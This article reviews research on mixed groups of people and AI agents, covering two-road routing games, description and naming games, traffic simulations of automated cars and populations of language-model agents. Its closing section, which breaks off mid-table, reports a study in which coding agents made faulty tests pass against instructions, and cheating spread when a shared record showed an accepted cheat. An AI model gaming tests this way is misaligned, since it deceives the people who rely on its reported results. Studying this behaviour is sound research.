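With ten agents, the average journey time was the same as in an all-human group, but agents spent nine minutes longer on the road than people did, a difference that monitoring only the average would have missed. With 15 agents, the gap was 37 minutes, close to the 40 minutes the formula gives if every agent takes one road (80 minutes) and every person takes the other (40 minutes).

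In real traffic, the delays would fall on the people who let an agent choose their road. When agents made up 75% of the group, someone who took back control and joined the five people on the emptier road would travel for 44 minutes instead of 80. If many agents' owners noticed this and did the same, the agent share would fall and traffic would be more evenly split between the roads. Nobody in the game could take back control from an agent, because the researchers fixed the number of agents and no person bore the agents' delays.

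### Whether recruitment could explain the result

The researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first, so groups with 5 agents tended to contain earlier arrivals than groups with 15. They also had to run six of the 24 groups on later nights, and they approved those sessions after seeing some of the earlier results.

The planned test compared eight sets of groups, each with one group at every share. In all eight, imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with 5. This result would have a 0.4% probability if the share had no effect and the sets were independent, but some sets shared a recruitment period. Treating linked sets as single units raises the probability to 6% under a narrow definition of linked and 25% under a broad one, the lowest values possible with so few units.

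Even so, recruitment is a poor explanation for the jump at 15 agents, because most of the imbalance there follows from the agents' choices, regardless of who the people are. Every group with 15 agents had an imbalance score of at least 0.24, while no group with 5 or 10 scored above 0.11. Recruitment could more plausibly have affected the small difference between 5 and 10 agents, or how quickly people adapted.

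### Other models and other messages

All 24 mixed groups used GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning switched off, so it answered without working through the problem first. The researchers tested other models and settings only in groups of 50 agents.

| Model | Tip only | Tip and warning | Agents avoiding the recommended road when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 96% |
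| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 87% |

*Average journey in minutes, over five runs.*

Every model mostly avoided the recommended road after a warning, but this lengthened some models' journeys much more than others'. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini's journeys much shorter and Luna's longer. At medium reasoning, Luna's default setting, the tip alone was enough to crowd one road.

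If these averages also held in mixed groups, then by the formula 1/(2*q*), people could offset the agents only up to an agent share of between 52 and 68%, depending on the model. The choice of model would change this critical share but wouldn't remove it. Nobody has yet tested this with people, or with several models in the same group.

Agents can also offset one another when only some of them get the warning, which produced the U-shaped result in the first section. Averaging the habits of warned and unwarned agents predicts the position of the low point better than its value. With 5 of 20 agents warned, this method predicts 60 minutes, but the actual figure was 65 because the split still varied from day to day.

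Similar reasoning suggests that people and agents could offset each other's habits in other tasks. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After learning how far off they were, human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while groups of language models overshot with a correction of 139%. If everyone kept these habits in a mixed group, the undercorrection and overcorrection would cancel out when agents made up about 38% of the group. Maini and colleagues did not test this prediction with mixed groups, and the models they used are now old.

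### When everyone gains by agreeing

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found that whether agents helped people settle on a shared word or description depended on how many agents there were. Unlike commuters, who do best when they choose differently, people in this task do best when they choose alike, so agents that think alike might be expected to help.

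Each group had 24 members, who played 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed all of them the same abstract figure, made of seven flat pieces. Both partners described it in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. More similar descriptions earned more money. The agents used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. The researchers told people that their group might include agents, but not whether it did or how many.

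Consensus strength is the average similarity between all pairs of members' descriptions in the last round.

| Agent share | People and agents | Consensus strength | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | 39% |

A few agents strengthened the consensus, more agents weakened it, and a large majority restored it, but around a different kind of description. With 12.5% agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 75% they listed shapes such as "triangle" and "square". The average score for how far a description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. People also agreed less with their group's final description when agents were in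 the majority, even though their own sentences had moved towards it.

#### Why people moved towards the agents

Chen and colleagues explain this through adoption, which is how far members change their wording to match a partner's, and persistence, which is how far they keep their own wording from one round to the next. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. The agents changed their descriptions less, and had started with similar ones because they all ran on the same model. A person who kept meeting agents therefore heard much the same description from supposedly different partners. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people moved significantly further towards the agents' original wording than agents moved towards people's.

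To test the explanation, the researchers kept the share of agents at 33.3% and changed their instructions. Agents told to keep their own wording weakened the consensus by a further 10% but had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. Agents told to copy their partners had less influence on those ideas and left the consensus about as strong as before.

The researchers also replaced the agents' model with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, keeping the agent share at 33.3%. Consensus strength rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had no stable alternative and converged among themselves. Changing the model raised consensus as much as increasing the agent share from 33.3% to 75% did.

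The agents also differed from a committed minority, which never gives way. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of 25% could overturn a convention. The agents here made up 33.3% of participants but sometimes gave way, and they disrupted the consensus without replacing it.

#### How much one group per share can prove

Judging by the number of participants, Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group at each share of agents. Their significance tests compare members of these groups, so they can't show how much two groups with the same share would differ. Chance early on can decide which convention a group adopts, or whether it adopts one at all. If the single human group happened to settle on "rabbit" quickly, that result would look like an effect of the agent share.

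The similarity measure could also produce part of the dip. Even if people and agents each agreed perfectly among themselves and ignored the other side, average similarity would be lowest near a 50% share, where mixed pairs are most common. This can't explain the whole dip, because it predicts a weaker consensus at 12.5% than at 0%, and a weaker one at 50% than at 33.3%, and the experiment found neither. People's movement towards the agents is more convincing evidence, because it appeared in three separate groups.

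Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for opinions in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions. At each step, a new participant chose the neighbouring statement that the group would be most likely to accept and rewrote it. After eight steps, a measure of polarisation was 0.45 with people only, 0.20 with equal numbers of people and agents, and 0.36 on average with agents only.

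A half-and-half mix brought opinions closer together in this experiment but weakened agreement in the description game. The tasks may explain the difference, since asking people to find a statement the group would accept encourages compromise. The difference could also be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed versions only once each. Across their 21 agent-only runs, a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.3, which is more than the gap between the human and mixed results.

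### A few random bots in the right places

The clearest evidence that a small share of programs can help a group comes from before today's language models. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, studied 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. *局部随机行为机器人可促进人类整体协作* (2017), a commentary in a Chinese journal, explains that players chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to choose colours so that no neighbours matched. In some networks, simple programs (bots) controlled three of the 20 positions, or 15%.

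A group can get stuck in this game when no player can reduce the number of colour clashes by acting alone. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange and a purple neighbour. If either changed colour, they would clash with another neighbour, so both stay green. A bot that sometimes picks a colour at random can break the deadlock, because its move makes its neighbours reconsider and may free a colour for someone else.

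Shirado and Christakis report that bots with a small amount of randomness, placed at the centre of the network, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. The gain was largest on hard problems, and people began to play differently with one another. The evidence is stronger than for the description game because the researchers ran 30 groups without bots and 20 with each type of bot, according to the supplementary information. But every mixed group had the same share of bots, so the experiment can't show whether ten random bots would help more than three or would disrupt the group.

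These bots helped because they were less predictable than the people around them, whereas the agents on the two roads caused crowding because they were more predictable. Copies of one language model don't automatically provide useful randomness, although a designer could add some.

A bot's role can also matter. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, people in 64 networks decided whether to benefit others at a cost to themselves. Bots that influenced who was connected to whom raised the cooperation rate from 60.4% to 79.4%. This worked better than the study's other uses of bots.

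### Raising money to avert a shared loss

In a collective-risk dilemma, group members must jointly pay for something that protects all of them, and each is tempted to let the others pay. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), each of six players started with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group raised at least 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it all.

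If everybody contributes 2 units per round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but can expect only 4 if they don't.

| Group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Six agents that people chose from a list | 13 of 15 (87%) |
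| Six agents that people configured themselves | 7 of 8 (88%) |

These agents were simple rules, such as "contribute 4 if the others gave less than 10 in the last round". Groups succeeded equally often when agents made up 0% or 50% of their members, and more often at 100%. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation acts as a commitment. Someone who chooses a rule in advance has to think about the whole game and can't later withhold money out of anger or fear that others will cheat. People who play alongside other people's agents can still withhold money for either reason.

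The pattern may also be due to chance. Across both types of agent-only group, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five. The choice of agents also favoured the mixed groups, because the researchers took them from groups that had already succeeded.

An earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that in mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of players thought the people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Players did not know which members were agents, so they may have assumed that the least generous members were agents. In a longer series of games, such a belief could make people contribute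 less.

*The art of compensation* (2022) models this kind of group as people who adjust their behaviour and agents that don't. This difference also decided the outcome on the two roads, where people made up for the agents' choices. In the collective-risk dilemma, people can make up for agents that contribute too little, but they can also contribute less when agents contribute a lot. Their choice may depend on the risk. Human groups mostly reach the target when the risk of loss is high and mostly fail when it is lower. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that language-model agents did not change their behaviour with the risk. Replacing people with such agents could therefore matter most when the risk is low, but the mixed groups played only with a 90% risk.

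## Traffic simulations from a few automated vehicles to all of them

Testing a 50% share of automated cars on a busy motorway would require thousands of vehicles. In a simulation, researchers can change one setting to replay the same rush hour, with the same cars leaving at the same times, at any share from 0 to 100%.

Traffic simulations have to replace every human driver with a formula. A simulation of traffic flow needs a rule for how people speed up and brake behind another car. A simulation of route choice needs rules for how people learn which road is faster, how often they take the slower one anyway, and whether they change their habits once automated cars arrive.

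### How many cars it takes to steady traffic

*An anisotropic traffic flow model with look-ahead effect for mixed autonomy traffic* (Hui and Zhang, 2024) models traffic on a one-kilometre ring road as a fluid with a density and a speed at every point. Human drivers adjust their speed to the density where they are. Connected automated cars adjust theirs to the average density over the next 100 metres, which they get from sensors and other vehicles. The two kinds of car are otherwise identical.

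Each run started with a wave in the traffic. With 10% automated cars, the traffic never steadied. With 20%, the waves shrank to smaller oscillations, and with 40% the traffic settled faster. Hui and Zhang tested no other mixes of automated and human-driven cars, so the threshold in their model could lie anywhere between 10 and 20%. When all the cars were automated, they settled much faster if they could see 100 metres ahead than if they could see only 15 metres or the whole ring. Seeing the whole ring probably helped less because traffic on the far side has little bearing on what a driver should do now.

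Bahavarnia and Taha calculated the threshold directly, using a model in which each car responds to the gap ahead, its own speed and the speed of the car in front. For every frequency that human drivers amplify, they divided the damping of one automated car by the amplification of one human driver, both measured in logarithms as in the chain condition. The smallest ratio, *J*, is the number of human drivers that one automated car can offset, so the critical share of automated cars is 1/(*J* + 1). They then searched for the controller settings that maximize *J* within fixed limits.

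When the limits are tight, very slow disturbances are the hardest to damp, and for those

*J* = [*a*₁² / (2*a*₁ + *a*₃² − *a*₂²)] × [(*b*₂² − *b*₃² − 2*b*₁) / *b*₁²]

*a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the strengths of a person's response to the gap, to their own speed and to the leader's speed, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the corresponding strengths for an automated car. The people in the example have strengths of 0.94, 1.5 and 0.9, which makes the first bracket 2.00. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ must each lie between 0.8 and 2, the best choice is 0.8, 2 and 0.8, which makes the second bracket 2.75. *J* is then 5.49 and the critical share is 15.4%.

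The critical share of 0.54% comes from reducing the lower limit to 0.01, which allows a much weaker response to the gap. Only halving *b*₁, to 0.4, would cut the share to about 4.5%, but faster disturbances would then be the hardest to damp.

Published thresholds therefore differ partly because researchers allow different controllers and assume different traffic densities. Where the automated cars are placed seems to matter less. Hui and Zhang found much the same eventual outcome whether they spread the automated cars evenly or put them in one block, although the block initially left larger waves among the human drivers. In Bahavarnia and Taha's calculation, as in the chain of followers, placement affects only how large disturbances get along the way. A step-by-step search for positions that limit these disturbances, with five automated cars in a ring of 32, gave positions 1, 9, 17, 21 and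 25.

Bahavarnia and Taha themselves see a huge gap between these results and real roads. Their calculation covers only small disturbances in a single lane with no junctions.

### When extra road capacity makes journeys longer

Automated cars can also follow one another more closely than human-driven cars do, so a road can carry more of them. This should shorten journeys, but drivers may respond by changing routes. Under selfish routing, everyone takes their own quickest route, and traffic settles when nobody can arrive sooner by switching.

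In *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, Mehr and Horowitz (2019) proved that total delay can rise with the automated share. In one of their examples, one-way roads run from town A to town B, from B to town C, and directly from A to C. Each of the first two roads takes one minute for every car on it. The direct road takes 90 minutes plus one for every car. Drivers from A to C can go direct or through B, and an automated car takes up a quarter as much capacity as an ordinary one.

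| Journey | Drivers | No automated cars | All A-to-B cars automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| Total for all drivers | 127 | 10,676 | 10,829 |

*Journey times in minutes.*

With no automated cars, one of the 20 drivers from A to C goes through B, and both routes take 109 minutes. Automating the 17 cars that travel from A to B makes that road much faster, so more of the drivers going to C take it. The two routes take equal time again when an average of 5.25 of the 20 go through B. The extra cars delay each of the 90 drivers on the road from B to C by 4.25 minutes, and this adds up to more time than the other two groups save.

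In this example, 13% of the cars are automated, and total delay rises linearly up to that share. But if all 127 cars were automated and every road gained as much capacity, total delay would fall to about 3,370 minutes.

Mehr and Horowitz also showed that a higher automated share never increases total delay if everyone travels between the same two places and automation raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion. If some roads gain more than others, total delay can increase, and in one of their examples it is higher with all cars automated than with none. If every road gains in the same proportion and delays grow linearly with traffic, automation can't raise total delay by more than a third, even when people travel between different places.

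### Cars that learn their own routes

A research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has simulated traffic in which automated cars learn routes by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. In the simulations, human drivers first commute for many days until their route choices settle. The researchers then replace some of them with automated cars. These cars drive exactly as people do, so any change in journey times comes from route choice.

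*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic in the Hungarian town of Csömör, with automated cars replacing 377 of 1,200 human drivers (31%). The researchers gave the automated cars different goals.

| Goal of each automated car | Automated cars' journeys | People's journeys | All journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
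| Shorten its own journey | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten everyone's journeys | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen people's journeys | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

*Change in average travel time, over three runs.*

Automated cars trained to shorten their own trips saved time by filling the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Cars trained to shorten everyone's trips made traffic worse overall, apparently because that goal was too hard to learn. A car can measure how long its own trip took, but its effect on other trips is a tiny part of the average travel time.

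To address this, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, calculated each car's effect on others by rerunning each simulated day without it and measuring how much time the other vehicles saved. In the German city of Ingolstadt, with 40% of cars automated, selfish routing lengthened other vehicles' journeys by 1.7%. Adding each automated car's effect on others to its goal cut that increase to 1.1%, and the automated cars also arrived sooner than under selfish routing. Giving that effect too much weight slowed traffic overall.

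#### Why learning may not settle

A single car learns the best route easily because the traffic around it hardly changes. When several cars learn at once, each one judges a route by a travel time that depends on which routes the others tried that day, so the others may have already left a congested road by the time a car learns to avoid it.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes, then replaced ten of them with automated cars that learned which route to take. They tested seven standard learning methods. With five of them, the cars were still choosing almost at random after thousands of simulated days, and the human drivers' average journey rose from 53 seconds to between 66 and 72. With the other two, the cars did settle, but only after hundreds or thousands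 of days, which is too long for a real city. With some methods, problems began with only three to five learning cars, or 14 to 23% of the traffic.

The harm to people also depended on the traffic pattern at the start of the simulation. This small network has a second stable pattern, in which everyone uses the other route and takes about 66 seconds. When the simulation began with that pattern, the same five methods cut people's average travel time to about 61 seconds, and only the automated cars lost time.

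#### How the advantage changes with the share

The advantage of automated cars can shrink as their share of traffic grows. In a simulation of Manhattan in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers at shares of both 12.5% and 20%, but their lead was smaller at 20%. This held for every goal the researchers tested, probably because the best routes fill up. Two shares are too few to show how far the advantage would fall.

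*Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) covered the whole range of shares, but with a single operator choosing routes for all the automated cars. The operator knew how 1,000 commuters would divide between two routes and tried to minimise its own cars' total travel time. When its fleet was small, it sent every car down the same route, which saved its cars time but slowed human drivers. When its fleet was large, it split the cars between the routes, and both groups travelled faster than before automation, with human drivers gaining more. An operator that controls most of the traffic has a reason to avoid causing congestion, because that congestion slows its own cars, but thousands of separate selfish cars would not have that reason.

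However, when the operator's goal was to slow people down, large fleets made traffic swing between the routes from day to day, which delayed everyone.

### Drivers who follow the same advice

Someone who always follows a navigation app still drives the car but lets the app choose the route. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow one service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They used routes from the services themselves and ran the simulation ten times at each share.

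In light traffic, emissions mostly fell as more people used navigation. In heavy traffic, they fell at first, but in most cases they stopped falling before everyone was using navigation.

| City | Service | Share of users with the lowest emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | All | 70–80% |
| Milan | Google Maps, TomTom | 100% |
| Milan | Bing Maps | 70% |
| Milan | Mapbox | 60% |
| Rome | TomTom's eco-routing | 70% |
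| Rome | TomTom's shortest routes | 60% |
| Rome | Google Maps, Mapbox, TomTom's fastest routes | 40% |
| Rome | Bing Maps | 20% |

In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without navigation, by 0.5% to 9.1%. They sent drivers onto main roads that were already busy, whereas in Florence the services moved traffic to a main road with spare capacity. At full adoption, drivers used 4 to 14% fewer road segments across the three cities.

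Using fewer roads isn't harmful in itself. When Cornacchia and colleagues simulated a single stream of traffic on an artificial grid of streets, emissions kept falling even as drivers converged on the same routes. The reduction levelled off when they added a second stream at right angles, because the fastest routes met at the centre.

These results help explain why other studies disagree. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) estimates that navigation saved users in Salt Lake City 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions, but it used data from the pandemic, when roads were emptier. An earlier simulation described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also found that emissions fell at around 50% adoption and rose above the starting level at high adoption. In that simulation, emissions were also above the starting level at low adoption,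 which Cornacchia and colleagues didn't find.

The simulated services gave advice for typical traffic and never adjusted it for the jams they caused. Live data might spread drivers out or send them all to the same alternative, as it did with the agents on the two roads.

### Results that depend on the driver model

The concentration of traffic is the most robust of these findings. Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that drivers without navigation judge the fastest route imperfectly, and traffic still concentrated when the researchers made those errors smaller or larger. The share of drivers using navigation at which emissions stop improving is less certain, because the simulated drivers never learn from past congestion. In the two-road game, people did learn and moved away from the agents. If drivers in Rome did the same, the benefits of navigation might continue up to a higher share.

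Mehr and Horowitz assume that everyone knows the quickest route, but their paradox can occur without that, as long as enough drivers switch to a road that has become faster. The size of the effect would depend on how many switch.

Small losses to human drivers, such as the 0.7% in Csömör, are much less robust. Jamróz and colleagues found that a fleet can exploit people less when they nearly always pick the faster route than when their choices vary more. In the simulation with 22 drivers, letting people occasionally switch routes reversed the ranking of the learning methods. Human journey times under the two methods that had settled rose from 51 and 56 seconds to 78 and 74, the worst results of all seven methods. The automated cars had settled again, but on the slower of the two stable patterns.

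Whether automated cars improve simulated traffic flow can depend on how the simulation models human drivers. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kerner, 2020) uses a model in which people accept a range of gaps to the car ahead, and free-flowing traffic at a slip road breaks down if a random disturbance grows large enough. Kerner gave some cars an adaptive cruise control that damps disturbances in a line of identical cars, so it would pass the usual stability test. Over a wide range of settings, those cars still created larger disturbances where traffic merged and made a breakdown more likely. Cars with a controller that accepted a range of gaps, as the simulated people did, had no effect or sometimes improved the flow. Kerner's theory deliberately departs from standard traffic models, and the two approaches can give opposite predictions about whether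 the same automated car prevents or causes jams.

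## Simulated populations made up of language-model agents

A simulation that contains only language-model agents runs on the same kinds of model that companies deploy, whereas a traffic simulation has to represent people with formulas. It shows what happens when agents make up 100% of the population, but not how people would respond. Researchers can also vary one kind of agent within the population, such as agents that cheat or never change their choice, while keeping everything else fixed.

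### How agents settle on a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a version of the naming game. The software repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions described a game with one partner, so it was given no indication that it belonged to a group. The groups still came to agree on a single letter, as did groups of 200.

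Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. When the only options were Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 70B at first chose each about half the time, but a preference for M appeared at their third encounter. Among agents that had failed to match a partner twice, once with each letter, those whose latest partner chose M switched to M 85% of the time, while those whose latest partner chose Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, more agents matched their partners by choosing it, which spread it further. A test of single agents with no history would have missed this preference.

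Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing outcomes of such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. In a 2025 reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models treated it as a two-player game. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would never have agreed on a single letter.

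Simulated agents have learned from published research, but this matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do than for explaining human societies, because deployed agents have learned from it too. However, a model that recognises a textbook game may behave more neatly in it than in unfamiliar work.

### A critical mass for each pair of conventions

Once a group had agreed on one of two letters, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the group ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Human groups in a similar game needed about 25%. In groups built on Llama 3.1, agreement on one of the letters collapsed even without any of these agents.

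In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues measured the critical mass for every pairing of eight words for emotions. For one DeepSeek model, the critical mass could depend heavily on the direction of change.

| Pair of words | Critical mass in the easier direction | Critical mass in the harder direction |
|---|---|---|
| V and VI | 3% | Over 63% |
| I and V | 21% | 29% |
| II and VIII | None needed | Impossible at any size |

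*The numerals stand for the words.*

In the original naming game, the two names are interchangeable, so replacing A with B is as hard as replacing B with A. Language models don't treat words as interchangeable. If agents return to one word more readily after a mixed run of encounters, the tipping point moves closer to consensus on the other word, and a smaller push can overturn that consensus.

These are true critical shares because they settle at fixed values once the population is large enough. But they are specific to a particular model and pair of conventions, so an operator that switched all its agents to a new model could suddenly change the critical mass without changing the agents' number or share.

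A population can also be easier to change than a high threshold suggests. Flint and colleagues found that a population that resists a direct change from one convention to another will sometimes move easily to a third convention, and from there to the second. The two steps together can require fewer committed agents than the direct change. Such routes are rare, making up under 10% of routes with one intermediate step. Making a third convention available can also raise or lower the threshold, so a test with two options may not predict what happens with three.

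### Why a test at one group size can mislead

Every member of these populations is an agent, so any change in behaviour as a population grows is due to its size alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026. They tested four models in the naming game with two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with live models.

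In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one, so that the group settled on the word its members had preferred less. The direction depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents mostly settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents mostly settled on "his".

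Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon spreads to nearly everyone. A large group averages out that luck, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Similarly, a coin with a 51% chance of heads will land heads in most of 101 tosses about 58% of the time, but in most of 10,001 tosses about 98% of the time. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

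The reversals are harder to anticipate. Given "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Probably the agents' first choices decided the outcome in very small groups, while in larger ones agents met more partners before anyone agreed, and their responses to those mixed histories favoured "gay". A developer who tested one agent, or five, would have predicted the wrong direction for a group of 24. A developer who tested only a group of 24 could still dismiss a mild preference as harmless, although it would become a certainty among thousands of agents.

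"Bias" here means a gap between what individual agents choose and what the group chooses. As Quadir notes in the announcement by City St George's, University of London, it does not mean a departure from human values.

Group size also affected results in other tasks. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence was the same or slightly stronger and the agents' own leanings were weaker, so large groups were probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as small ones. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents cut a measure of efficiency from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, although most models completed more tasks in total.

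### Seven agents and too few places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents competing for a scarce resource, such as charging points for electric cars. Unlike conventions, which reward agents for making the same choice, this competition rewards them for choosing differently. As in the El Farol bar problem, agents that request a place in a round win if all the requests fit, and agents that hold back win if there are too many requests.

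Each agent contains a small language model that reads the number of requests in recent rounds and, in effect, forecasts whether the next round's requests will fit. It also has a disposition *p* between 0 and 1. If *f* is the forecast chance that the requests will fit, the agent requests a place with probability

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

An agent with *p* = 1 follows its forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. In some populations, agents adjusted *p* according to their results. In the most elaborate population, they also formed groups with similar agents.

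When places were scarce, identical agents that chose independently at random caused the fewest overloads, identical agents that learned caused the most, and populations that mixed different models fell in between. With four or more places for the seven agents, mixed populations that learned caused the fewest overloads, and with five or more they hardly ever overloaded the system. The ranking changed when there was about one place for every two agents, including in populations of 11 and 15.

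Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. The agents that chose at random requested a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven, so their average demand matched the capacity. In the mixed populations that learned, dispositions started evenly spread between 0 and 1. If those agents made similar forecasts, the ones that followed their forecasts and the ones that opposed them cancelled out, so on average 3.5 of the seven requested a place, regardless of the forecast or the number of places.

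| Places for seven agents | Average demand matches capacity | Each agent requests half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

*Chance of overload when agents choose independently.*

The two columns cross between three and four places, which is also where the ranking of Johnson's populations changed. With one place, the most elaborate population overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% in the table. Much of the harm when places are scarce therefore seems to come from agents asking too often. When places are plentiful, agents ask too seldom, which accounts for much of the benefit because it prevents overloads, but it also leaves places empty.

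Johnson also reports that some agents in that population won 84% of rounds when there was only one place. But total requests stayed within that limit in just 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine in ten of those wins came from holding back while others overloaded the system, rather than from getting the place.

### When diversity protects

Johnson concludes that mixing models increases overload when places are scarce. This is compatible with the case for diversity, because the comparison is with identical agents that already choose independently. Diversity protects by making choices less correlated, and these agents' choices have no correlation to reduce. Identical agents that learn from the same history can all make the same choice, and mixed populations overloaded the system less than those agents did.

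Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their theory, agents can avoid making the same choice if they are different enough or can reliably choose at random. Language models are poor at choosing at random. When the researchers asked for any valid answer to a question, such as the name of a city, and rewarded players for differing from a partner, two copies of one model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. Pairing different models reduced the overlap, and so did telling a model to list many answers and then pick one at random.

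When the reward was for matching, pairs of different models did worse than copies of one model. The copies agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

Even so, diversity can't fix demand that is too high on average. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three agents shared one place. Groups whose agents were all told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds. Groups told to be cautious overloaded it in 25%, about as often as random choices matched to the capacity. The instruction affected overloading more than whether the agents' choices were correlated.

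### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that build on one another's work can also copy bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that wrote computer programs. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Each problem came with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

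Among agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. The share was 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", and 4% when the record contained only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
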